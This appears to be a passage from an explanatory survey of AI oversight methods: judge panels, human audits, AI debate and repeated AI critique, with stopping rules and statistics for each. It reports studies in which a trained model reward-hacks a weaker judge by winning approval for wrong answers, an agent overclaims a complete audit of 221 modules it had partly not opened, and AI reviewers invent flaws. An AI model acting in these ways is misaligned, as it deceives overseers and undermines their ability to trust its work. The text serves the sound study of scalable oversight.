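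A judge that only repeats another adds nothing, so Zhu and colleagues' method leaves it out. When they added four exact copies of one judge to two pools, the method chose the same panels as before. A rival method, which calls every judge and estimates how reliable each one is, gave the duplicated votes too much weight. Its prediction error rose from 0.206 to 0.286 on LLMBar, a test of how well judges assess whether answers follow instructions.

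The stopped panel used fewer judgments but was usually less accurate than the best method that called every judge. Its prediction error was higher in nine of ten settings and practically equal in the tenth. The table shows six of these settings, where a call to an AI judge counts as 1 and an automatic check, such as a code test, counts as 0.1.

| Task | Error with every judge (cost) | Error with stopped panel (cost) | Increase in error |
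|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (code that may pass only the public tests) | 0.0067 (6.1) | 0.0097 (1.5) | 45% |
| RewardBench (better of two answers) | 0.0201 (7.0) | 0.0291 (1.8) | 45% |
| MATH-500 (difficult mathematics) | 0.0536 (5.0) | 0.0678 (1.7) | 26% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 0.1804 (7.0) | 0.1884 (3.5) | 4% |
| JailbreakBench (safety) | 0.1069 (7.0) | 0.1094 (2.3) | 2% |
| Arena100K (human preferences) | 0.2286 (7.0) | 0.2321 (1.0) | 2% |

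For the safety task, most buyers would accept a 2% increase in error to save two-thirds of the cost. For code, a 45% increase in error could easily cost more than the extra calls, especially at the prices Scarinci and colleagues paid, which were about a tenth of a cent per verdict ($290.50 for 267,246 verdicts). The same gain in prediction might be worth a few cents in a chatbot ranking and thousands of dollars in login code, and a threshold of 0.005 doesn't account for that difference. The engineer should set the threshold from her own costs.

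A stricter threshold doesn't always reduce accuracy. On LLMBar, raising it from 0.001 to 0.020 cut the average panel from 4.1 judges to 2.0 and lowered the error from 0.195 to 0.183. More judges produce more patterns of verdicts, so each pattern has fewer labeled examples and the estimates become less reliable. The choice of specialists was also unstable. Even the most frequent pairings of a judge with a kind of item on LLMBar appeared in only five or six of ten random splits of the data.

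The method also tries judges one at a time, so, like the rule that looks one vote ahead, it can stop even though two of the remaining judges would be useful together. Zhu and colleagues suggest testing pairs or larger groups as well. This requires more computing but no new verdicts, because every candidate has already judged the labeled items.

### When to stop sending verdicts to people

People can catch mistakes that AI judges share, but their time is expensive. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses which of an AI judge's verdicts people should check. The judge first picks the better of two answers to each of many questions. The program estimates how likely a person is to agree with each verdict, then sends people a batch to check. It favors verdicts with estimates close to 50% and verdicts that differ from those already checked. It then uses people's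 answers to update its estimates for similar verdicts and begins another round.

After each round, the program calculates four measures:

- the average change in its estimates
- the share of picks that it has switched from "probably right" to "probably wrong" or back
- the change in the amount of support that unchecked picks receive from similar trusted ones
- the number of new human checks

The procedure stops when at least three of the four measures stay below their limits for a set number of rounds, or when the rounds or the budget for human checks run out. The limits test for stability, so the procedure can stop while the estimates are still wrong. It could also stop because people are slow to reply. If no new human checks come back for several rounds, the fourth measure is zero and the other three are less likely to change.

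On 2,949 comparisons of answers to coding questions, GPT-5.4 agreed with people 63.9% of the time. After about 101 human checks, the program's corrected picks agreed with people 67.2% of the time, while four standard methods reached 59.5% to 63.2% with 590 checks each. The program used human labels efficiently, but when it stopped, people would still have disagreed with nearly a third of its picks. Choosing which picks to check made only a small difference. In a test with another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the improvement was 3.3 points with the program's choices and 2.8 points with random ones.

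Checking mainly the uncertain verdicts can miss shared mistakes, because when all the judges make the same mistake, their verdict looks certain. Scarinci and colleagues sent experts all 1,416 cases in which the majority disagreed with the original label, but they needed a separate random audit to estimate how many errors remained among the other 11,310. The engineer likewise needs people to check some of the changes her panel approved unanimously.

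She can use the cost rule to decide when to stop. Suppose a person charges $30 to check an approved change, and catching an unsafe one saves $2,000. The check pays for itself if more than 1.5% of checks catch an unsafe change. If 5% of approved changes are unsafe and a person catches half of those, each $30 check saves $50 on average, while another AI judge with the same blind spot saves nothing. If the first 200 checks find no unsafe change, the catch rate is probably below 1.5%, and she can stop having a person check every approval. She should still have people check a small random sample, because the rate may change when she replaces the coding agent or the judges.

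## How long must a debate run before the judge can rule?

If the engineer used judged debate for her login change, one AI model would argue that the change is safe and another that it isn't. She would have to choose how many exchanges to hear before ruling. She couldn't wait for the debaters to agree, as she might with a panel discussion, because their job is to keep disagreeing.

### What a longer debate can settle

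In theory, a longer debate lets the same judge settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a program whose running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length (polynomial time). Without a debate, the judge can settle only questions it can answer in that time. When one debater proposes a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. An opponent's reply extends the range again, and computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that every further step does too.

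If the number of steps can also grow polynomially, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the yes/no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

Suppose the debaters disagree about the output of a program that runs for a billion steps, too many for the engineer to retrace. Alice states the output and the program's state halfway through. If her output is wrong, at least one half of her account contains an error, and Bob says which half. Alice then gives the state in the middle of that half, and Bob chooses again. After 30 exchanges they disagree about a single step, which the engineer can check herself. If she ruled after 20, the disputed part would still be about a thousand steps long, and she would know little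 more about who is right than she did at the start. The method works only if the program involves no randomness.

Debates about code can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The programmer traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one library call, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code. The judge can rule on a debate like this once the remaining dispute is small enough to check.

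### How much of the debate the judge must read

A judge may need to read only a small part of a long debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work separately from the debate's length. Its measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) of the question and the transcript that a judge must inspect to be sure of ruling correctly.

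Suppose a circuit of s gates can compute the answer, where each gate combines two bits into one. The debate then works as follows:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, which takes s bits.
2. Bob either accepts her account or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂(s) bits.
4. The judge reads Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which takes 3 bits, and checks whether they fit together.

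The judge therefore needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the transcript, where s is the number of gates in the circuit. For a circuit of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) gates, that is 23 bits out of more than a million. Doubling the circuit raises the limit by one bit.

The same paper describes a shorter debate in which the judge reads more. The debaters start at the circuit's final gate and take turns choosing which input to trace back, until they reach a bit of the question. If the circuit has 1,000 layers, the debate takes about 1,000 turns, and the judge reads every turn plus one bit of the question. That comes to 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for the very long debate.

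The paper's main theorem extends this to everything that debate can decide efficiently. For a question of n bits, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits proportional to log(n). In the proof, Alice also writes out the judge's own calculation, so that Bob can point to an error in it. The paper's figure of around 20 queries for a million-bit question, however complex the problem, is the minimum for any answer that depends on every bit of the question. The upper limit is still tiny, but it depends on the size of the circuit that checks the debate. The formula gives 43 bits for a circuit with n² gates and 63 for one with n³.

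Although the judge reads little, it can't rule early. It doesn't know which bits to inspect until Bob names the faulty gate at the end of the debate.

A small experiment by Irving and colleagues also suggests that choosing the right evidence can matter more than seeing more of it. An image classifier given only four pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 48.2% of the time on its own and 85.2% of the time when competing debaters chose the pixels. With six pixels, the figures were 59.4% and 88.9%. The two extra pixels raised accuracy by 11 points without a debate and by less than four with one.

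### When neither debater can find the flaw

These theorems assume that both debaters play optimally with unlimited computing power and that the judge always judges the small final claim correctly. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error.

Suppose Alice defends an unsafe login change with 99 supporting claims, one of which is false. Bob has good reason to think the change is unsafe, but all 99 claims look plausible to him. If he challenges one at random, he has a 1 in 99 chance of picking the false one. If Alice defends each challenged claim with 99 more, his chance of tracing the error through three levels is about one in 970,000. More rounds help Alice because each gives her another place to hide the error. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in debates between people about tricky physics questions.

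*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a form of debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the error. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a probability that she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Bob suspects an error that he can't locate, he can lower his probabilities for many claims, and he wins unless Alice can show that a particular probability is unreasonable.

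The paper proves that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, with computing effort comparable to hers. But Alice can lose with a correct argument if its conclusion depends on small differences in those probabilities. To be sure of winning, she needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities change slightly. An earlier version of the main theorem rested on a faulty definition of stability, which three later co-authors found and corrected.

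Those three and Brown-Cohen improved on the protocol in October 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI research agent that defends an assumption by saying that most papers in its field support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do. If most of the papers don't, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she says that 50 of 99 do, a single false claim could overturn the conclusion, and Bob's chance might be only 1 in 50. The new protocol lets Bob show that such an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice then loses immediately.

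Bob's one-in-four chance corresponds to a sensitivity, ρ, of 4. If the debate continues through d levels of claims, his chance of exposing a lie is at least:

1/ρ^d

With three levels, a single debate has a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, so a judge who hears Alice win one has learned very little. To have a 95% chance of exposing a lie, the judge needs about 190 debates in which Bob makes fresh random choices. The calculation is the same as for rare dangerous behavior in an evaluation. Running 190 debates is still far less work than checking the full tree of Alice's claims, which would have 970,299 at the lowest level.

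Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on a given problem if it can ask for human judgments but knows nothing about how people make them, so they call their protocol instance-optimal. In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every question. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

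### Judges who chose when to stop

In the first experiment to find a clear benefit from debate on a realistic task, the judges decided when to end it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges hadn't. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was to be right and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was:

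log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

This is the value of information in another form. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of an answer, and her confidence is accurate. If she stops, her expected score is −0.47. Suppose another round would either raise her confidence to 98% or lower it to 50%. For her current 90% to be accurate, the chances of these outcomes must be 83% and 17%. Her expected score after the round, including the penalty, would be −0.33, so she should continue even though she is already fairly sure.

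| Session | Number | Average rounds | Judge's accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 2.7 | 84% | −0.89 |
| One person arguing one side | 96 | 4.0 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 3.8 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 arguing one side | 76 | 4.2 | 80% | −1.16 |

A judge who declared the answers equally likely at the start and stopped there would have scored −1. In three of the four settings, the average judge scored lower, partly because of the penalty for extra rounds.

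Judges of debates between people sometimes stopped too soon. In 25% of the debates they got wrong, they had ruled after one round, before either side could answer the other's opening. In another 8%, they had ruled immediately after changing their minds. The percentages imply about 24 wrong verdicts, with about six in the first group and two in the second. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations, which would be an easy rule for the engineer to adopt.

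We can't tell from these figures how length affects accuracy. To judge whether one-round verdicts are riskier, we would also need to know how many correct verdicts came after one round. Simply comparing short and long debates could mislead, because judges may hear more rounds when the question is hard. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the number of rounds themselves.

### What extra rounds add

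Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, fixed debates at three rounds, partly because Michael and colleagues' judges had tended to stop too early. Three rounds also let each debater attack in the second and defend in the third. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they heard no arguments.

They also tried up to six rounds with AI judges on 400 questions, and the judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. The accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, fell significantly after the second round, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed about as accurate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also used three rounds as standard, and found no significant effect when they cut the number to one. As with the stability tests for expert panels, a non-significant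 result doesn't prove that the number of rounds made no difference.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a newer experiment that gives stronger evidence. The experiment used 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles. One AI model solved each problem, and a second copy of that model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the first model defend its solution without a critic.

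The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in the reviewed transcripts where it reached the right verdict.

| Debater and judge | Problems | Change in score | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
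|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, but it remained significant.

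Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. This is more informative than the lack of a significant effect, because it means accuracy changed by at most six points, and by less if some verdicts became correct while others became wrong.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings. Still, before paying for more rounds, an engineer should find out whether her critic catches more bad changes than her judge does alone.

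The experiments don't contradict the theory, because their debaters gave short free-form speeches instead of narrowing the dispute at each step. Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of the debates human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had used poor evidence. One common fault was repeating quotations from earlier rounds. Another round of repetition doesn't make the dispute any easier to check. In the billion-step example, by contrast, the engineer would have nothing she could check without the later exchanges.

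Extra rounds may also be more useful in training than in judging finished answers, since a rebuttal that seldom changes the verdict may still change what the model learns. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. A weaker judge made the hacking start sooner, but adding a rebuttal after the critique made up for this.

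Debates need a word limit too. In early runs without one, the critic's messages grew much longer, and the critic won almost every debate because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of up to 150 words, although they acknowledge that a critic sometimes needs more space to explain a flaw.

### Can the judge stop when she feels sure?

The engineer could end the debate as soon as she is 95% sure. But she would then be stopping when her confidence is unusually high, which will sometimes be just after a persuasive speech that the other side hasn't answered yet. So even if she is well calibrated after a fixed number of rounds, she could be wrong in more than 5% of the debates she ends this way. Trials that stop early exaggerate a treatment's benefit for a similar reason.

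Suppose each speech for the wrong answer has an independent 10% chance of making a judge 95% sure of that answer. If the judge hasn't already ruled for the right answer, the chance that at least one of five such speeches succeeds is 41%. An ideal judge would avoid being misled this way by allowing for the reply that might follow each speech.

The most relevant evidence comes from Michael and colleagues, whose judges could stop whenever they liked. When those judges ended a debate between people with at least 95% confidence, they were right only 88% of the time. A rule of stopping at 95% confidence, intended to limit errors to 5%, would therefore have produced an error rate of 12%. Below 90% confidence, the judges tended to be right more often than they expected.

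Human judges were more reliable in Khan and colleagues' study, with an overall accuracy of 88%. They gave verdicts with at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. This implies that the remaining verdicts were right about 77% of the time. But every debate had already run for three rounds, so the result shows that confidence can help decide which verdicts to accept, not that judges could have stopped as soon as they reached 75% confidence.

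AI judges are a poorer guide. In the same study they were consistently overconfident, and GPT-4 Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident even when swapping the order of the two answers reversed its verdict. Newer judges may also become less accurate after a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) ran debates of three turns per side about scientific and technological developments. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. People improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, and their most confident verdicts were more reliable. The researchers had about half the judges start with a false belief about the topic, which partly explains the low figures.

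Hearing only one side can make a judge's confidence even less trustworthy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who started with mainstream views and gave a wrong answer both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0% after a one-sided argument and by 9.9% after a debate. A judge who waited to feel sure could therefore have stopped on a wrong answer in either setting.

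The engineer can test a confidence rule on past changes whose outcomes she knows. She should run every debate to full length, record the judge's confidence after each round, and work out where the rule would have stopped and whether the verdict at that point was right. If 59 such verdicts in a row are correct, she can be 95% confident that the rule's error rate is below about 5% on similar changes. She can also compare these verdicts with the full-length ones to see whether the later rounds improved accuracy.

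The judge can also base her decision on checks rather than on how sure she feels. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes such a rule for a person questioning a single AI model. The person asks for a detail, checks it, and rejects the claim if the check fails. Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers.

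Suppose each check has at least a one-half chance of catching a false claim. Each passed check then doubles the imaginary dollar from the betting method, and the engineer accepts the claim once she has at least $20. That takes five passed checks, and a false claim has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing them all. This guarantee is anytime-valid and doesn't depend on how persuasive the model is.

More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail, because the model may answer badly or the engineer may make a mistake. If a true claim passes each check 98% of the time, it passes all five checks about 90% of the time. If the engineer required 20 checks, she would reject about a third of the true claims.

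## When has the search for flaws gone on long enough?

When the engineer asks for critiques of her login change, one valid report of a serious flaw outweighs any number of approvals. But agreement doesn't make a report true. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which describes a way of finding software bugs with AI agents, reports a case in which more than 80 agents unanimously agreed that a security flaw existed when it didn't. The engineer can often check a report by testing for the flaw. Deciding whether to ask for another critique is harder, because it depends on flaws nobody has reported yet.

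### Interviewing until little new comes up

Researchers who interview people have a similar problem because they can't know what the next person would have told them. Many stop at saturation, the point where further interviews add little or nothing new. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the idea in 1967 for building theories from interviews, and other researchers later applied it to lists of themes.

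Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, proposed a procedure with three settings:

- The base size is the number of interviews at the start whose themes serve as the yardstick.
- The run length is the number of recent interviews in which the researcher counts new themes.
- The threshold is the ratio of new themes to base themes at which she stops.

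In one example, the first four interviews produce 37 themes. Interviews 5 and 6 add seven more, or 19% of 37. Interviews 6 and 7 add four (11%), and interviews 7 and 8 add one (3%). With a threshold of 5%, the researcher stops after the eighth interview. If she had continued to the twentieth, she would have found at least four more themes.

Guest and colleagues tried the rule on three real sets of 40 to 60 interviews, which they resampled in random order 10,000 times. By the time the 5% rule indicated saturation, the interviews had typically produced only 62–83% of the themes in the full set. Lowering the threshold to zero raised this to 69–90%. The lowest figures came from the most varied group, women in Kenya and South Africa.

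Missing a rare theme in interview research matters less than missing a rare flaw. Common themes tend to come up early, and a researcher who wants to know what most patients think may lose little by missing the rare ones. But a flaw that few critics notice may be the one that lets an attacker in. If each critic has a 10% chance of noticing it, six independent critics will all miss it 53% of the time.

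Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate*, object to the idea of saturation itself. In their approach to analysis, the researcher creates themes by interpreting what people said, rather than finding them already in the interviews. There is therefore no fixed set of themes to exhaust, and the decision to stop is always a judgment. They also consider the usual criteria, such as whether a theme needs one mention or three, to be arbitrary.

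The objection is weaker for software bugs, which exist whether or not anyone finds them. But the engineer still has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw, and her count of new flaws depends on that decision.

### Estimating what nobody has found

A saturation rule doesn't estimate how much is missing. The Good–Turing method, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next report will describe a new flaw:

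flaws reported exactly once / total number of reports

If an engineer has 30 reports and six flaws appear in only one report each, the chance that the next report will reveal a new flaw is about 6/30, or 20%. To see why, suppose she sets aside one of the 30 reports at random. There is a 6 in 30 chance that it is the only report of its flaw, in which case the flaw would be new to someone who had read the other 29.

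Software testers use the method in fuzzing, where they run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) treats each path through the program as a species and each input as a sighting. If 50 paths have been taken exactly once after a million inputs, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 1 in 20,000. *STADS* found that estimates based on the waiting times between recent discoveries were unreliable, so two or three critiques without a new flaw are weak evidence that the search has gone on long enough.

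According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), when testing has exposed no error, the Good–Turing figure is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one. It then serves much the same purpose as the 3/n limit does for an evaluation that has found no bad cases.

Good–Turing estimates the chance of finding a new flaw, but not how many flaws remain. A 20% chance could come from one flaw that critics often notice or from a hundred that they rarely notice.

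Capture–recapture estimates the number. Biologists developed it to count animals by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose one critic finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with six in common. The second critic found six of the first critic's 12, or half. If that critic also found half of all the flaws, the total is twice 10:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

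Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 flaws, so about four remain. The estimate is rough, because with such small numbers a standard 95% interval for the total extends to about 25. If the critics had both found only two of the same flaws, the estimated total would be 60, and they would have found 20 of them. A large overlap therefore suggests a thorough search, provided the critics search independently.

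### Critics with the same blind spots

Suppose the code contains 40 flaws, and neither critic can detect 20 of them because both run on the same model. The critics could still find 12 and 10 of the other flaws, with six in common, and capture–recapture would still estimate a total of 20. In the extreme case, the engineer runs one critic twice and gets the same 12 flaws both times. Capture–recapture then estimates a total of 12, and Good–Turing estimates a zero chance of finding anything new because every flaw appears twice.

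Capture–recapture can fail even when the critics aren't identical, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose two critics each find 90% of ten easy flaws and 10% of 30 hard ones. Each would find about 12 flaws, and about eight of those would be the same, so together they would find about 16. The estimated total would be 17, so the search would look almost finished with about 24 flaws still missing. Good–Turing is less affected by differences in difficulty, but it predicts only what more critics of the same kind would find.

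Software engineers have tested capture–recapture as a way to decide whether to inspect a document again. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared the method's estimates with data from real inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low.

The accuracy of such estimates in fuzzing is harder to check, because nobody knows how much of a large program any input could reach. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) presents a plan to test 12 estimators on artificial programs for which the answer is known. A reliable estimate also shouldn't change when researchers group the inputs by different lengths of time, so the plan includes checking this on 32 real programs.

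For AI critics, Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, provides data for a direct check. AI auditors read 110 short programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. One model flagged 10.7% of these programs in a single reading and 30.0%, or 33 programs, in at least one of eight readings. The average gain from the eighth reading implies that 17 of the 33 were flagged only once. The jackknife, an estimator that Liyanage and colleagues plan to test, adds most of these single sightings to the number found:

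33 + 17 × 7/8 = 48

The estimate was less than half the true total of 110. After 12 more readings by two other models, the auditors had flagged 53 programs, already more than the estimate. Six models flagged 78 in a total of 40 readings. Some of the rest may have been impossible to spot. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of the 57 programs the first three models missed, the written instructions didn't settle what the hidden tests expected.

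One of the three models would have satisfied almost any saturation rule, because its eighth reading raised the share of faulty programs flagged by only 0.23 points. Yet it had flagged just 3.6% of them. Dong had run it at a setting that made its answers nearly identical each time. These figures count only the findings the model rated as serious. When Dong included minor findings, the model flagged 59.1% of the faulty programs, but also 34.0% of the correct ones.

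Capture–recapture did much better with two critics that worked differently. In another of Dong's experiments, a program that checked data against its documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty items, and an AI auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, so both flagged the same 45. The estimated total is 92 × 65/45, or about 133, close to the true 140. This is only one example, but it suggests that an engineer who can get two critiques should get them from different kinds of critic.

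She can also change the instructions. Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to look for what the visible tests didn't cover. On a subset of 56 faulty programs, the number flagged in one reading rose from 10 to 25. The share of correct programs flagged also rose by 12.5 percentage points, though that increase could be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues prove that passing an audit shows a system has no serious weakness only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weakness that exists. Critiques from a single model can't meet that condition if the model can't detect the flaw, no matter how many are collected.

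### Testing the critics with planted flaws

The engineer can estimate how many flaws her critics miss by planting some herself. If the critics find 14 of 24 planted flaws (58%) and seven real ones, there may be about 12 real flaws in all. This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones.

In *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (Kwon, 2026), an AI reviewer found 14 of 24 planted flaws in one pass. Two versions with a second pass found 18 and 22. But the flaws were in only eight pieces of work, and neither improvement was statistically significant once Kwon accounted for flaws being in the same piece.

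Tests with planted flaws also show that critics may stop after finding one. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), AI auditors checked records containing two planted errors. They reported exactly one in 62–100% of tasks and both in at most 33%.

A critic's own account of its search is also weak evidence. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that reported having "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program. That was true, but the agent had never opened 85 of the modules, and it missed two of the four planted flaws. The engineer should check the log to see which files the critic opened.

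### When later critiques are mostly wrong

In the experiments described earlier, one independent critique gave most of the benefit of a judged debate. A second might catch flaws the first missed, but it might also add more false ones. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Per item, the first review found about 2.6 planted errors and made 5.2 false reports, twice as many. The table shows what a second review added.

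| What the second reviewer saw | New real errors per item | New false reports per item | False reports per real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item and the first reviewer's questions | 0.34 | 3.94 | 12 |
| The item, the questions and the author's answers | 0.37 | 3.24 | 9 |
| Only the item | 0.43 | 4.47 | 10 |

Song's explanation is that a reviewer who must report something new will invent a flaw once the easy errors are gone. Reviewers who saw the author's answers also sometimes criticized those answers instead of the item. In a smaller pilot, a third round lowered the overall score further.

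Whether the second review is worth reading depends on how much time a missed flaw would waste. Given the earlier figures for time spent on checking and false alarms, a report that would save 300 minutes is worth checking if it has at least a 15% chance of being right. About a third of the first review's reports were right, but only 8–10% of the second's, so the engineer should stop after one. If a missed flaw would waste 1,000 minutes, the minimum falls to 5%, and she should order the second review. *GBQA* (2026), a test of AI agents that look for bugs in games, likewise argues for putting discovery first, because people can filter out false reports but a missed bug may reach users.

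Song's counts may also overstate how many reports were false, because a report of any genuine flaw other than the five planted ones counted as false. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) examined 27 cases in which AI reviewers rejected a supposedly correct fix. In 24, the reviewer had named a real defect, and in 18 of those the official fix had the same defect.

Evidence from real code reviews is mixed. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) told models to look again for bugs they had missed. GPT-5.2 found 32.8% of known bugs instead of 27.0%, but the number of useful comments for each useless one fell from 5.1 to 1.95. For the smaller GPT-5-mini, that ratio fell from 2.9 to 0.9.

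Eight months later, the same team reported a better result in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026). When the four models tested criticized and revised their own reviews, each found a larger share of the bugs, and a larger share of its comments were useful. The difference may come from the instructions, since a model that revises its review can delete weak comments as well as add new ones. But the later study also used more AI graders. Even the best systems found only about a third of the known bugs.

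*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* reported the same trade-off in 2024. With settings that produced longer critiques, the models caught more real bugs but also reported more that didn't exist.

Invented flaws usually inflate the estimates of what remains, because two critics seldom invent the same one. In the capture–recapture example, suppose three of the first critic's 12 reports and two of the second's 10 are inventions, and the six shared reports are real. Removing the inventions lowers the estimated total from 20 to 9 × 8/6, or 12, of which the critics have found 11. In the Good–Turing example, if four of the six flaws reported once are inventions, removing them lowers the estimated chance of a new real flaw from 20% to 2/26, or 8%. The engineer should therefore check the reports before calculating either estimate, because a critic that keeps inventing flaws will keep making the search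 look unfinished.

She could instead keep only the flaws that several critics report. Song found that accepting a report when two of three independent reviews agreed gave the best overall score, 0.393 compared with 0.376 for a single review. That score weights finding errors and avoiding false reports equally. For login code, she would do better to test each serious report, because by voting she would discard a serious flaw that only one critic noticed.

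### Revising past the best version

Many AI systems critique a piece of work, revise it and then critique the new version. Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, studied such a loop for writing advice to Japanese rice farmers. They trained a model to predict yields from data on 28 fields and charted which factors influenced its predictions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote advice based on the chart. It then reviewed its advice, wrote code for further analyses and rewrote the advice using the results, ten times in all.

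Twelve crop scientists and 14 AI judges scored the 11 versions in random order, without knowing which came first. They rated each version from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, such as clarity and practicality. The table shows the average scores, with the original advice as version 0.

| Judges | Version 0 | Best version | Version 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (version 3) | 2.64 |
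| AI judges | 4.78 | 6.21 (version 4) | 5.18 |

The early revisions made the advice more specific. Version 0 recommended shallow flooding in hot periods, while version 3 gave water depths in centimeters and temperatures at which to act. Later versions became long and abstract, and the crop scientists' score for conciseness fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.3. Their score for attention to costs rose, although the data contained nothing about costs, so the model had no basis for its economic advice.

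As a group, the AI judges placed the peak within one version of the crop scientists' choice on each of the seven criteria and on the average. Individual judges varied widely. Gemini 3.0 Pro came within one version on seven of these eight measures, but Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did so on only one.

The AI judges' scores were less useful than their rankings. An engineer who accepted any version scoring at least 5 would have accepted version 10, which the crop scientists rated worse than the original. The AI judges also ranked version 10 above version 0. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest choosing judges that have matched experts on a pilot, stopping when the best score so far no longer improves, and having experts check the selected version. The engineer has to save every version, because she can recognize the best one only after seeing later ones score lower.

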